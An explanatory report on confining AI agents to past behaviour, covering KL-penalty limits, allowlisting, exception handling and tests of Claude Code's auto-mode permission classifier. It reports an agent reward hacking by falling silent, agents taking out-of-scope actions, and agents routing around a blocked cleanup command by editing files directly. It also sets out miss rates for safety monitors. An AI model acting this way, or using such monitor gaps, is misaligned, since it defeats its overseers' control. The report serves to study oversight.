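A company could train a model on the log to estimate those probabilities, including for situations the log does not cover. Language model developers already use a similar method when they train a model to predict text, then reward it for good answers and penalize it for moving too far from its original predictions. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that such a penalty may fail to restrain an advanced agent, even if the model learned from people who would never misbehave.

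The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ π(*a*) log(π(*a*)/β(*a*)), where π is the agent's behavior and β is the learned model's prediction. The penalty is large when the agent often does something to which β assigns a very low probability. But β is only an estimate. Suppose a trusted clerk would never make a certain payment, but the model gives it a probability of 1 in 1,000. An agent that makes the payment one time in 1,000 incurs no penalty for it, even though the agent's KL divergence from the real clerk is infinite.

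This matters most after something happens for the first time. For any hypothesis that fits what trusted people have done so far, there is another that predicts the same behavior until some event *E* first occurs, and a relentless pursuit of the agent's goal from then on. Both fit the record equally well, because *E* has never happened. A careful learner that prefers simple explanations gives the second hypothesis less weight, but not zero.

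The odd hypothesis's weight relative to the ordinary one depends on how many extra bits it takes to describe the event, the goal and one further number, not on how much data the learner has. Each extra bit halves the weight, so with 20 extra bits the odd hypothesis has about a millionth of the weight of the ordinary one. An agent that switches to the odd behavior after *E* then incurs a total penalty of at most about 14 nats, the unit of KL divergence when the logarithm is natural. The total stays bounded because each odd action makes the odd hypothesis more credible and the next odd action less surprising.

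As the log grows, it includes more of the simple events, and those that have yet to occur for the first time take longer to describe. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of these remaining events grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. The designer therefore cannot count on a larger log to justify a looser penalty.

They also ran an experiment with the language model Mixtral. An agent played a teacher in short written conversations and earned a reward when the student's replies sounded positive. The agent could diverge from Mixtral's predictions by a total of 10 or 20 nats per conversation. With 20 nats, it learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Most of the divergence came in the first few replies, and staying silent after that added almost none.

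Another model compared these conversations with ones in which Mixtral played the teacher unaided, and rated Mixtral's better in 89 percent of cases. With the smaller allowance, it still rated Mixtral's better in 85 percent. Ten nats correspond to odds of about 1 in 22,000, and the researchers doubt that even that many real conversations have a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence.

The experiment supports the claim that an agent can easily shift a learned model toward simple behavior that people would not show. It did not test the claim that the best-scoring behavior tends to be simple, which the theory also needs, and the outcome it produced, a silent teacher, is much less serious than a catastrophe. The theorem concerns an idealized learner that no computer can run. It still seems sound as a warning about learned models of normal behavior, because the problem comes from careful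 reasoning about unfamiliar situations, and better reasoning would not remove it.

The trouble arises when an agent searches for reward among everything the learned model has not ruled out. A system that only imitates does not search this way, and Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that even advanced imitators would probably not cause human extinction. A fixed list of account numbers avoids the problem by blocking every unlisted account. A learned score of how normal an action looks has no firm boundary, so it is weaker protection, especially if developers also train the agent to score well on it.

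### Asking when the record is silent

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the learned model's average prediction with the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible hypothesis gives an action. If three equally plausible hypotheses put the chance that a clerk would pay a new account at 0, 2 and 10 percent, the average is 4 percent and the minimum is 0. As long as the true description of the clerk is among the hypotheses, the minimum never exceeds the clerk's real probability, so anything the clerk would never do gets 0. The minimums for all possible actions usually add up to less than 1, and the agent uses the remaining probability to ask for help. It asks less often over time. However, the researchers had no practical way to compute the minimum for a large model.

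Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, propose a later design that needs no penalty for diverging from a learned model. The agent's real rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but it starts out believing that a reward as low as −*L* is possible. After a long run of good rewards, it therefore believes that trying something new could raise its reward only a little but could lower it a great deal.

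If the agent puts the chance of receiving −*L* forever at *p*, its expected reward is at most 1 − (*L* + 1)*p*. It hands control to a trusted mentor whenever its expected reward drops to −1 or below, which must happen once *p* reaches 2/(*L* + 1). With *L* = 999, a chance of 0.2 percent is enough. New events raise *p* because past rewards provide little evidence about what follows an unprecedented event.

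Ebtekar and Cohen prove that, if *L* is large enough, this agent has much the same guarantee as Cohen and Hutter's 2020 design, that it will never be the first to cause a given kind of event. Each additional bit needed to describe the event doubles the required *L*. A larger *L* also raises the number of times the event must have happened before the agent can cause it, so the design can require many precedents where a simple list requires one. The agent eventually performs at least about as well as its best mentor almost all the time, and the share of time mentors are in control tends to zero.

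Like the idealized learner in the earlier theorem, this agent cannot be run exactly on any computer, and Ebtekar and Cohen have not tested an approximation. They acknowledge that it treats good and bad new events alike. The agent cannot be the first to achieve a result that requires more skill than any of its mentors has. More capable or more adventurous mentors would extend what it can do, but someone would first have to establish that those mentors are safe.

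## Application allowlisting in organizations

Most of the evidence about confined agents comes from benchmarks and proofs. Organizations have longer experience with a simpler form of confinement, application allowlisting (also called application control), in which a computer runs only programs on an approved list.

### From a clean machine to a closed list

An IT department first needs a baseline, a record of the programs its computers are supposed to run. It can build one by combining software vendors' descriptions of their own files with entries for its in-house programs, or by scanning a clean machine. Sedgewick and colleagues define a clean machine as one that no end user has ever accessed.

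The department then chooses how the allowlisting software recognizes a program. A path rule permits everything stored in a given folder. A hash rule permits only files with a known hash, which changes whenever the file does. A publisher rule checks the file's digital signature, which shows who issued the file and that nobody has altered it since.

Next, the software runs in monitoring mode while the department adds missing programs to the list. The department then switches a few computers to enforcement, so that any remaining mistakes affect only a few people. *Application Control*, a product page from the security vendor LimaCharlie, describes much the same sequence, with blocking turned on "when the reports go quiet". Even after a month without reports, the list can still lack a program that someone opens only once a year.

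Software updates show most clearly how the rules differ. Suppose the accounts department uses version 4.1 of an invoicing program, and the publisher releases version 4.2 to fix a security flaw.

| Rule | Version 4.2 | Old version 4.1 | Another program from the same publisher | Malware saved in the program's folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path | Runs if it is in the same folder | Runs if it is in the folder | Blocked unless it is in the folder | Runs |
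| Hash | Blocked until someone adds its hash | Runs until someone removes its hash | Blocked | Blocked |
| Publisher | Runs | Runs | Runs | Blocked unless it has the publisher's signature |

The hash rule blocks both the repaired program and malware because neither has a known hash. Until someone updates the list, the accounts department either cannot open the program or keeps using the version with the security flaw. The publisher rule allows the repaired program without extra work, but it also allows everything else the publisher has signed, including programs the company never wanted and old versions that attackers know how to exploit. The protection a path rule provides depends on how well the company controls who can save files in the folder.

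Sedgewick and colleagues consider a combination of signatures and hashes the most accurate method, but warn that it can take a lot of work to maintain. Many products reduce the work with a "trusted updater", such as the program that installs security patches. Any file the updater installs goes on the list automatically. The company is then approving a source of software rather than each file, so an attacker who takes over the updater can add anything to the list.

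An ordinary allowlist controls whether a program may start, but has little control over what it does next. A planning guide from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, includes a "behavior-based" variant that permits defined sequences of user and system behavior. For example, a list might record that an application routinely and legitimately starts other processes or writes to the disk. This is the closest that office software comes to confining an agent to previously observed behavior. In CISA's description, however, people define the permitted sequences, whereas a system such as AgentGuardian learns them from logs.

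### Where a closed list fits

Sedgewick and colleagues consider allowlisting most practical on centrally managed computers with a consistent workload. Their simplest example is a public kiosk that runs only a web browser and security software. Allowlisting can also work well on an office laptop if the laptop comes with every program its user needs and the user lacks the administrator rights to install more or disable the list.

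They strongly recommend the method for high-risk computers, where security matters more than unrestricted functionality. For ordinary managed offices, they advise weighing the security benefits against the disruption before adopting it. They consider it generally infeasible for home and small-office computers, because nobody manages them centrally. Phones are difficult because much of their value comes from getting new apps quickly and cheaply, but a company can still run its own app store and approve each app once for everyone.

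Industrial control systems, which run equipment such as factory machinery, are harder to classify. They use a few specialized programs, so their allowlists can be easier to maintain than an office's. But the machinery has to keep working even during a cyberattack, and wrongly blocking a program could stop it.

According to the handbook, allowlisting also requires dedicated staff, as antivirus software does on a large network. They have to add new versions to the list, remove unsafe old ones and quickly correct false blocks. If an organization has such staff and its operating system already includes allowlisting, Sedgewick and colleagues advise using it at least in monitoring mode. By these criteria, an invoice agent with one job and one owner is a good candidate for a closed list, while a research agent that needs different software every day is not.

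### Employees who vote on the list

Google found a way to run an allowlist without having IT staff approve every program. Vumetric's *Would you let users vouch for unknown software's safety with an upvote* (2021) summarizes the company's reasoning that blocking all unknown software works but may limit productivity, while blocking only software known to be unsafe takes a lot of vetting.

Google built an allowlisting program for Macs called Santa. In its "lockdown" mode, Santa blocks any program not on the list. An employee whose program is blocked can open a second system, Upvote, look at an analysis of the file from the malware-scanning service VirusTotal, and vote to allow the program. Google Cloud calls this social voting and compares it to peer review. According to Google's documentation, some users' votes count for more than others', and a rule can apply to one computer or to all of them.

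Slides from the 2024 MacSysAdmin conference describe a version with two vote thresholds, one to allow a program for particular users and another to allow it across the whole company. North Pole Security's *Social Voting*, which promotes a commercial version, adds that known malware is never eligible for a vote. Once a program has enough votes to be allowed for everyone, the next person who opens it sees no prompt.

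Voting saves the most work on popular programs. If three votes are enough to approve a program and a thousand employees want it, 997 of them don't have to do anything. Voting helps much less with a program that only one person needs, and many of the requests that remain once the popular programs are on the list are probably for programs of this kind.

Employees who vote for a program are mostly confirming that they want it and that scanners haven't flagged it. They hardly inspect its code. They could be fooled into voting for new malware that no scanner recognizes, which is what an allowlist is supposed to stop. Weighted votes and rules limited to one computer make such malware less likely to spread, but they do not remove the problem.

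North Pole Security credits social voting with keeping more than 100,000 Google Macs in lockdown for over a decade. The Upvote team wrote that "social allowlisting works at Google" when Google archived the public code, which it no longer had the resources to support. Both statements come from people with an interest in the system, and neither includes a count of false blocks or prevented attacks. Still, Google probably would not have kept the system for so long if it had regularly stopped the company's many programmers from working.

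Praetorian, a security firm, adopted Santa and Upvote for engineers whose work is hard to predict. *Implementing Application Whitelisting with Google Santa and Upvote (Part 1)* explains that these engineers download hacking tools and write implants, the hidden programs that attackers leave on a victim's computer. Before enforcing the list, the firm studied how its employees worked and approved commonly used programs in advance. *Implementing Application Whitelisting with Google Santa and Upvote (Part 2)* reports that this dramatically reduced the number of programs employees had to approve for themselves. In the MacSysAdmin slides, administrators similarly approve 80 percent of the software during monitoring and leave 20 percent to votes, although those round numbers look more like a rule of thumb than a measurement.

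Praetorian also found a large gap in Santa's coverage. Santa can block any compiled program, but scripts in languages such as Python, Perl or Bash can still run. A script is a text file that another program, called an interpreter, carries out. If the interpreter is on the list, an employee can use it to run unapproved code. Some allowlisting products can check individual scripts, but others can only permit or block a whole scripting language, and blocking one would be a serious loss to anyone who programs in it. Coding agents do much of their work through shell commands and scripts, so a list of approved programs would do little to confine them.

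### A requirement that half of Australia's agencies meet

The Australian government publishes figures on how many of its bodies meet a standard for application control. Application control is one of the Essential Eight, a set of security measures from the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the government's cyber security agency. ASD grades each measure from Maturity Level 0 to Level 3. Since July 2022, departments and other government bodies that are not separate corporations have had to reach at least Level 2 on all eight.

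According to ASD's *The Commonwealth Cyber Security Posture in 2025* (2025), 57 percent of government bodies were at Level 2 or higher for application control in the 2022–23 financial year, 36 percent in 2023–24 and 48 percent in 2024–25. The 2024–25 share was lower than the 81 percent for restrictions on Microsoft Office macros, which are small programs inside documents, but higher than the 34 percent for multi-factor authentication. Only 22 percent of bodies reached Level 2 on all eight strategies.

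The survey covered 180 bodies, of which 101 were bound by the requirement. If 48 percent of the 180 met the standard for application control, about 86 bodies met it. Even if all 86 were bound by the requirement, about 15 other bound bodies would have fallen short, and the real number is probably higher.

In November 2023, ASD tightened Level 2 to require a yearly review of the rules and the use of a blocklist recommended by Microsoft. An agency could therefore have dropped below Level 2 without changing anything on its computers, so these figures do not mean that a fifth of Australian agencies abandoned their allowlists that year. A body below Level 2 may also be enforcing a simpler allowlist, so the other 52 percent did not necessarily lack one.

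Allowlisting already blocks every unapproved program, but ASD added a blocklist because attackers were increasingly "living off the land", which means using legitimate programs already on the victim's computer. Such a program can be on the allowlist for good reason and still help an intruder.

Fifty-nine percent of bodies told ASD that old technology had also affected their ability to implement the Essential Eight, down from 71 percent a year earlier. They most often kept old systems because they had no dedicated funding to replace them or no viable replacement. These answers concern all eight measures, so they do not show how much old systems interfered with application control in particular.

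ASD's survey is also weak evidence of how well allowlists work. ASD responded to 408 security incidents reported by government bodies in 2024–25, compared with 406 the year before, while the share of bodies at Level 2 for application control rose by 12 points. But the number of attacks may have changed too, and only 35 percent of bodies reported at least half of their incidents to ASD. Sedgewick and colleagues write that a properly configured allowlist can stop most malware, which is plausible given how it works, but they give no measurements.

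On 15 October 2026, ASD launched a successor to the Essential Eight, the ASD Essentials, and it is keeping both frameworks available during the transition. Agencies must keep meeting their current obligations until regulators tell them otherwise. Information Age's *ASD overhauls Essential Eight with new cyber framework* (2026) reports that the new framework gives organizations more choice in how they achieve security, instead of prescribing a fixed set of technical controls. Prins Ralston, chief executive of the Australian Computer Society, told the magazine that it is better to ask whether security works than whether someone ticked the box, but that somebody has to answer that question.

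### One network for the US Navy

The US Navy had a different problem. It had accumulated too much software to list easily. In 2000 it was planning the Navy Marine Corps Intranet, a network for about 360,000 users. *Information Technology* (2002), a report from the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, describes the aim as replacing thousands of independent networks, applications and other systems with one secure network. A contractor would supply standard computers and software at a fixed price per "seat".

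Before the Navy signed the contract, GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2000) warned that weaknesses in the Navy's strategy were putting the project at unnecessary risk. The Navy planned to award the contract that June, a deadline GAO considered aggressive.

In October 2002, Rear Admiral Charles Munns said that the Navy had started with more than 100,000 legacy applications on thousands of separate networks. Route Fifty's *Group analyzes NMCI while services lighten app load* (2002) reports that the Navy and Marine Corps were still cutting that number, although thousands of computers had already moved to the new network. The original total was roughly one application for every three or four planned users. Even if it took only an hour to decide whether to keep each application, reviewing 100,000 would take one person about 50 years of full-time work.

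Moving to one network forced the Navy to decide which applications to keep, although it was not installing an allowlist in the narrow sense. A company has to make the same decisions if it chooses the applications on its allowlist by judgment, but it can skip most of them by approving whatever is already running. That would have been much quicker for the Navy, but it would have kept the redundant and insecure programs along with the useful ones. Confining an AI agent to the behavior in a year of logs, without much review, involves the same tradeoff.

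Standardization also affected how workplaces paid for their computing. Navy shipyards and air depots had to recover all their costs from the customers whose ships and aircraft they repaired, so a more expensive computer would raise the price of a repair. Congress had GAO study the effect, and in 2002 GAO reported that issues affecting the cost were still unresolved. GAO's *Information Technology* (2006) described the network as a ten-year, $9.3 billion program serving about 550 sites.

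The Navy was still trying to get rid of old systems two decades later. GAO's *DOD Financial Management* (2026) reports that in December 2020 the Navy acknowledged that it had wasted billions of dollars on redundant and obsolete IT systems. It began a new effort to consolidate and retire them, and says it has since ended at least 11. These systems may not have been among the original 100,000 applications, but they suggest that one large cleanup does not permanently prevent an organization from accumulating unneeded software.

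### Why some lists held

An allowlist can stay fixed when its users rarely need new software, as at a kiosk. Google's employees did need new software, and its allowlist seems to have lasted because a blocked employee could start getting a program approved immediately, and one group's approval could spare everyone else from seeking their own. Google kept blocking unapproved programs but loosened its control over who could approve them.

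The Navy had to review its inventory while it was moving people to the new network, whereas Praetorian studied what its employees used before it blocked anything. Praetorian's job was also much smaller, so the order of events cannot explain the whole difference. But the Navy's experience suggests that an organization should count its programs before it sets a date for enforcing a list.

Australia's experience shows that a legal requirement alone does not make every agency comply. An agency with an old system and no money to replace it cannot fix that with a stricter policy. Google and Praetorian had another advantage, since both employ people who can build or adapt security software. An ordinary company that copied their voting system might not get the same results, especially if its employees couldn't tell a useful program from a dangerous one.

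The size of the inventory, the speed of approval, and having staff who can maintain the list therefore all seem to matter. None of these organizations compared similar offices with and without a closed list, so nobody can say how much each factor contributed. The successes also come mainly from companies describing their own systems, while the Navy and Australian agencies had to answer to outside auditors or surveys, so failed lists at private companies may have attracted less attention.

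### Whether the costs fall with time

Defenders of allowlisting argue that it takes the most work in the first few months, because an administrator has to approve each common program only once and most later requests concern programs that few people use. Praetorian's experience supports this argument. Approving common software in advance left its employees with far fewer programs to approve.

Allowlisting can take less work after the initial review, but some work remains. In an invented example, a company uses 300 programs and spends 20 minutes reviewing each, for a total of 100 hours. It then adds five programs a month, which take less than two hours to review. If it uses hash rules, it must also record every update. With one update per program each month and two minutes per update, that takes another ten hours a month. Publisher rules remove almost all of this extra work. The defenders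 are right that the work falls in both cases, but with publisher rules the company keeps it low by trusting everything its publishers sign.

New work can also arrive steadily, as it did in the laboratory that Enck's team studied. Outside events add more, as they did for Australian agencies when ASD tightened its standard. The experience of long-term users can understate the burden an allowlist would place on everyone, because people who often need new software are more likely to stop using the allowlist. The person who kept CodeShield longest, for example, rarely installed anything.

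Sedgewick and colleagues argue that a list that takes more work to maintain may still cost less in the long run if it prevents more incidents, because incidents are expensive to clean up. For example, if a list costs $60,000 a year in staff time and a serious malware infection costs $300,000 to clean up, the list pays for itself if it prevents one infection every five years.

That calculation leaves out the time employees lose when the list interrupts their work. If 500 employees each lose half an hour a month and their time is worth $40 an hour, the interruptions cost another $120,000 a year. That is two-thirds of the total cost, and it doesn't appear in the IT department's budget. To break even, the list would have to prevent an infection every 20 months.

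## Exceptions and approvals

No list of permitted actions covers everything people legitimately need, so an organization that uses one must also decide how to grant exceptions. An exception is permission, for one case or permanently, to do something not on the list. Exceptions let a confined agent do some of the work it otherwise couldn't, but each one also allows an action that has no precedent.

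### Before, during or after the action

Suppose the invoice company signs a contract with a new supplier of printer paper. If the purchasing manager checks the supplier's account number that day and adds it to the list, the company has reviewed the exception in advance, and the agent can pay the first invoice without stopping. If nobody does this, the agent has to stop at the first invoice and ask. A clerk can then grant the exception on the spot by checking the account and approving the payment. The company could also let the agent pay at once and have someone audit the payment later.

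Hospitals use the term "break-glass access" for acting first and answering for it afterward, by analogy with the glass on a fire alarm. *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record* gives the usual conditions. A clinician may override the normal controls in a true emergency but must state a reason, the system logs the access automatically, and someone reviews it later.

Advance review takes the least work per action, because one decision can cover years of payments, but it only helps with needs that somebody foresees. Approval on the spot can handle unforeseen needs, but it delays the action. Break-glass access removes the delay by letting the agent act before anyone reviews the action, so the review comes too late to prevent harm. It therefore suits actions that are urgent and easy to undo, unlike most payments to unknown accounts, which can wait and are hard to reverse.

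### Six hundred requests a day

Suppose a company runs 200 agents, each taking 300 actions a day, for a daily total of 60,000. If 1 percent of those actions match no precedent and each requires an exception, the agents generate 600 requests a day. At five minutes per request, review takes 50 hours a day.

Each agent asks only three times a day, but that adds up to 600 requests. Six reviewers doing nothing else for eight hours can handle 576, so the backlog would grow by 24 a day. With a seventh, they could keep up on average, but agents can also work overnight, and their requests would then wait until someone arrived. The 600 excludes mistakes and attacks, many of which also match no precedent and need a decision.

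The company can shorten the reviews, but a clerk who spends one minute on a request has no time to phone the supplier. It gains more by letting each decision cover later requests too. If one approval covers four requests on average, clerks make 150 decisions, which take 12.5 hours a day. Loosening the matching rule until the novelty rate halves would save 25 hours a day but reduce protection somewhat.

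Auditing afterward takes just as long unless the company checks only a sample. Checking 5 percent of the 600 takes two and a half hours, but gives the auditor only a one-in-twenty chance of catching any particular bad action. Even if ten of the day's exceptions were harmful, the auditor would have a 40 percent chance of finding at least one.

### Exceptions at a Norwegian hospital

*A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Røstad and Edsberg, 2006) examined the access logs of a hospital's electronic patient records. Staff could open some records because of their role and others through an exception mechanism. They used the mechanism so often, and in so many parts of the hospital, that Røstad and Edsberg concluded its use was no longer exceptional.

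A later review, *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice*, gives figures for what appears to be the same Norwegian study. Staff had authorized themselves to open the records of about half of 100,000 patients, and about 45 percent of users had done so. A single self-authorized look-up is enough to include a patient's record in the count, so the first figure is not the share of all look-ups that were exceptions.

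Røstad's doctoral thesis, *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), explains why clinicians needed the exceptions. Care is often unpredictable and hard to fit to strict rules, and in a crisis a doctor's need for information comes before privacy. Hystad (2014), in *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal*, a Norwegian master's thesis on access to patient records, adds that treatment often crosses departments. Hystad also repeats Røstad's point that most safety-critical systems refuse access when in doubt, while hospital systems allow it. An allowlist also refuses access when in doubt, and the exception mechanism restored the hospital practice of allowing it.

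Most of this access probably served patients, but the log could not establish that. Røstad and Edsberg found the log too large to audit for misuse. The recorded reasons were often standard phrases or gave no useful information, and an entry is little help to an auditor if its reason would fit any case.

Other hospitals have the same difficulty. *Explanation-Based Auditing* (2011) reports that the University of Michigan Health System collected over 4 million access records in one week. Reading them at one per minute would take almost 1,700 people working full time. Hospitals therefore tended to investigate when someone complained, or to watch the records of well-known patients. A simulation in *Access Control in Heterogenous Health Care Systems* covered only cases where staff had extended their own access. Even then, a large hospital could not feasibly audit every case, and checking a few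 percent was a very large job.

Norwegian rules call for access to patient records to be based on a decision about the patient's care, not only on a staff member's role. Hystad surveyed users and administrators of a system built on this principle and took reports from its database. Users still relied heavily on exceptions, and nobody systematically followed up on the long logs. Riksrevisjonen, Norway's national audit office, examined four hospital trusts and found that employees could see more than their work required and that the trusts did not systematically check employees' access.

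Røstad proposed fitting access rules to how care is actually delivered, which should reduce the number of exceptions. *Explanation-Based Auditing* proposes using software to look for a reason for each access, so that people need to review only the unexplained ones. The invoice company could do the same by matching each new payee against signed contracts. If contracts or other records explained 90 percent of the 600 requests, 60 would remain, or five hours of work. The explanations would have to come from records the agent cannot edit, since it could otherwise fabricate them.

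### Approving without looking

Coding agents usually ask for exceptions by showing the user a command and waiting for a yes or no. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 percent of these prompts but reject 39 percent of the plans that the agent presents.

Figures like these are often a sign of approval fatigue, in which people stop reading what they approve, but they do not prove it. If 97 percent of commands are harmless, a perfectly careful user will also approve 97 percent. A plan gives the user more to disagree with, and the user may reject a safe one because it uses the wrong design.

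Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behavior it was measuring. Partway through each session, Anthropic changed the text of one permission prompt to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. Anthropic's automated classifier, which powers a setting called auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. It blocked 800 that testers had approved, and testers refused only six that it had allowed, so adding human review to the classifier would have raised the total blocked from 937 to 943.

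The testers refused a smaller share of the dangerous commands as a session went on, falling from about 17 percent early in the session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. A reviewer at the company with 200 agents would reach 50 requests in a little over four hours.

Anthropic sells Claude Code, and it ran this study while preparing to make auto mode the default. The testers also worked in a test environment, so they may have been less careful than developers whose own code was at stake. Still, that would not easily explain a gap of 75 percentage points. The experiment also did not measure how many harmless commands each side would have blocked, which is a bigger problem because a reviewer who refused everything would have scored 100 percent.

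People do better in some settings. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions, such as sending messages and spending money. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to decide on each action individually stopped roughly 60 percent of those seven, a figure calculated from the differences Yan reports between groups. They saw only 18 prompts, each describing an everyday action, whereas Anthropic's testers had to notice a bad shell command in a long series of ordinary ones.

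### Rules that permit nearly everything

Users who tire of prompts can write a standing rule, which is an exception reviewed in advance. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5 percent of active command-line users had written at least one rule allowing shell commands. Five percent allowed any command, and another 43 percent allowed any command that starts an interpreter such as Python, which permits almost as much. Anthropic's wording leaves it unclear whether those two percentages refer to all users or only to those with a rule. Very broad rules are common either way, since nearly all rule-writers had one if the percentages refer to all users, and about half did if they refer only to rule-writers.

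Some users also skip the rules. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that bypasses permission checks, and 62 percent of users had either used that mode or told the program to stop asking about shell commands.

Broad approval rules are a reasonable response to a prompt that appears dozens of times a day, but they undo the confinement. A rule that allows Python in order to approve one harmless script also allows every script the agent writes later.

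In Yan's experiment, some people set four rules before the agent started, one each for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. Each rule could be "allow", "ask" or "never". People chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions one at a time. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but did not reliably save time once Yan included setup time.

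The rules also gave less protection. About 60 percent of the overreaching actions went through, compared with about 40 percent when people approved every action and 46 percent when a model reviewed them. Of the 148 that went through, 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule, and people approved the other 133 when asked. Yan did not isolate the reason for the higher approval rate. Perhaps participants felt that the actions had already been checked against their rules. Asking people to write their own list does little good if they mostly use it to put off decisions.

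### Judging harm instead of precedent

In auto mode, a model decides whether to approve actions. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) says that, from version 2.1.283, interactive terminal sessions start in this mode by default on every plan. Anthropic's engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) explains how the mode worked at launch.

The program first allows read-only tools and anything the user's narrower rules permit. It ignores rules broad enough to let arbitrary code run, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the check. It also allows edits to files inside the project folder, which developers can review in their version history. Everything else, including shell commands and requests to websites, goes to the classifier.

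The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to approve an action, and removes tool results because they may contain an attacker's instructions. A quick first stage answers only yes or no and leans toward blocking. A second stage reasons about whatever the first one flagged. If the second stage also blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, a person takes over.

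More than 20 default rules describe what to block, such as destroying data, sending internal data outside or switching off security logs. The classifier also checks whether the user authorized the action. It can therefore allow a harmless command that nobody has run before and block a familiar one aimed at the wrong target. Confining an agent to precedent tends to block the first command and allow the second, unless the rules check the target.

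In the case of the supplier who changed banks, checking precedent works better than using a classifier that receives only the instruction "pay this week's invoices" and the payment call, because those inputs don't show whether the account number is new.

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, and the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of the harmless ones. The first stage alone would have blocked 8.5 percent of them. At the 0.4 percent rate, the company with 60,000 actions a day would have 240 false blocks instead of 600 requests, and its agents could usually find another way to proceed after a block.

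The classifier missed 17 percent of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user authorized. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. It also missed 5.7 percent of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. Sometimes it treated the user's approval of a similar action earlier in the session as consent, an error that a loose precedent rule would also produce.

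Anthropic's later post reports further results in auto mode's favor, though some are weak evidence. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent in auto mode. But users choose their own mode, and people doing risky work may well prefer to approve actions themselves. In an outside test of prompt injection, none of 720 attacks succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode. Only 0.09 percent succeeded with the checks off, so most of the resistance came from the models themselves.

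### Why one test found 17 percent and another 81

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the first independent test of auto mode, in which 81 percent of the actions that exceeded the user's authority went through. The benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 requests for jobs such as canceling computing tasks, restarting services and cleaning up old files. Each request has a clear aim but deliberately vague limits.

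Part of the gap comes from actions the classifier never checked. Of 253 actions that changed something, 36.8 percent were edits inside the project folder, which auto mode allows without a check. When the usual cleanup command was unavailable, agents got the same result by editing the underlying files. Of the 160 actions the classifier did check, it allowed 70.3 percent of the bad ones and blocked 31.9 percent of the good ones.

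The rest of the gap comes mainly from the choice of cases. Anthropic collected real actions that an employee had denied or someone had flagged afterward, so a person had already recognized that something was wrong. Ji and colleagues wrote requests that did not state the boundary and compared each action with a hidden answer key. They attribute the difference to the workload and do not say that it contradicts Anthropic's figure.

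In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in November with newer versions of three products. The checkers missed 54 percent of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 80 percent in Alibaba's Qwen Code and 93 percent in OpenAI's Codex. But 132 of the 143 actions broke rules that appeared in neither the request nor anything the agent had read. For example, a user asked the agent to delete old files for a range of tickets, and the rule against deleting other people's files appeared only in the answer key. No checker could have inferred that rule with certainty, although a cautious one might have requested confirmation.

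When the team added the missing limits to the requests and had the checkers judge the same actions again, both kinds of error fell.

| Test of Claude Code's auto mode | Bad actions missed | Good actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, employees' ordinary work | not measured | 0.4% |
| Anthropic, real cases of overreach | 17% | not measured |
| Anthropic, commands shown to paid testers | 11% | not measured |
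| Ji and colleagues, vague requests, all actions | 81% | not stated |
| Ji and colleagues, only actions the classifier saw | 70% | 32% |
| Yang and colleagues, vague requests | 54% | 37% |
| Yang and colleagues, same actions with limits stated | 8% | 2% |

The 54 percent is 13 of only 24 actions, and the same checker missed 16 when it judged them again without the added limits. Both counts are far above the two actions, or 8 percent, that it missed with the limits. The agents also improved when they repeated all 128 tasks with the limits stated. None of the three attempted an out-of-scope action, and Claude Code left the system in the correct final state in 94 percent of tasks, up from 25 percent.

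Yang and colleagues took their limits from the answer key, so the limits were complete and correct. In practice, somebody has to write them, and a busy user's instructions are seldom both. A log of the agent's past actions might supply some of the missing limits. If an agent has only ever deleted its own user's files, a precedent rule that checks ownership would hold the deletion of a colleague's files for review, even if nobody had stated that limit. None of these studies tested written limits together with a precedent rule.

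A checker that judges actions by their harm can also approve actions that break a limit it was given. Codex's checker rates both how well the user authorized an action and how risky it is. With the limits stated, it rated 30 out-of-scope actions low on authorization and medium on risk, then approved 16 of them, nearly always because it judged the effect to be small or reversible.

A checker also doesn't know everything a command will do. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a user who asked Claude Code to deploy a project by running a particular program. Auto mode allowed it, but the program also overwrote the project's source code. The paper proposes running the command in a sandbox first, then approving or blocking it based on a short report of what changed. Approval took a median of 3.2 seconds and cost about 2 cents per task, far less than five minutes of a reviewer's time. However, a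 trial run cannot show the effects of a real payment or email, because those occur outside the sandbox.

### How companies divide the decisions

*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes three companies that use auto mode. Anthropic published the accounts to promote the product, but they show which decisions the companies kept for people. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, had earlier built a tool in which a small model approved the routine 90 percent of actions and sent the sensitive ones to a person. If the company with 200 agents sent one action in ten to a person, its reviewers would get 6,000 requests a day, which would take 500 hours to review.

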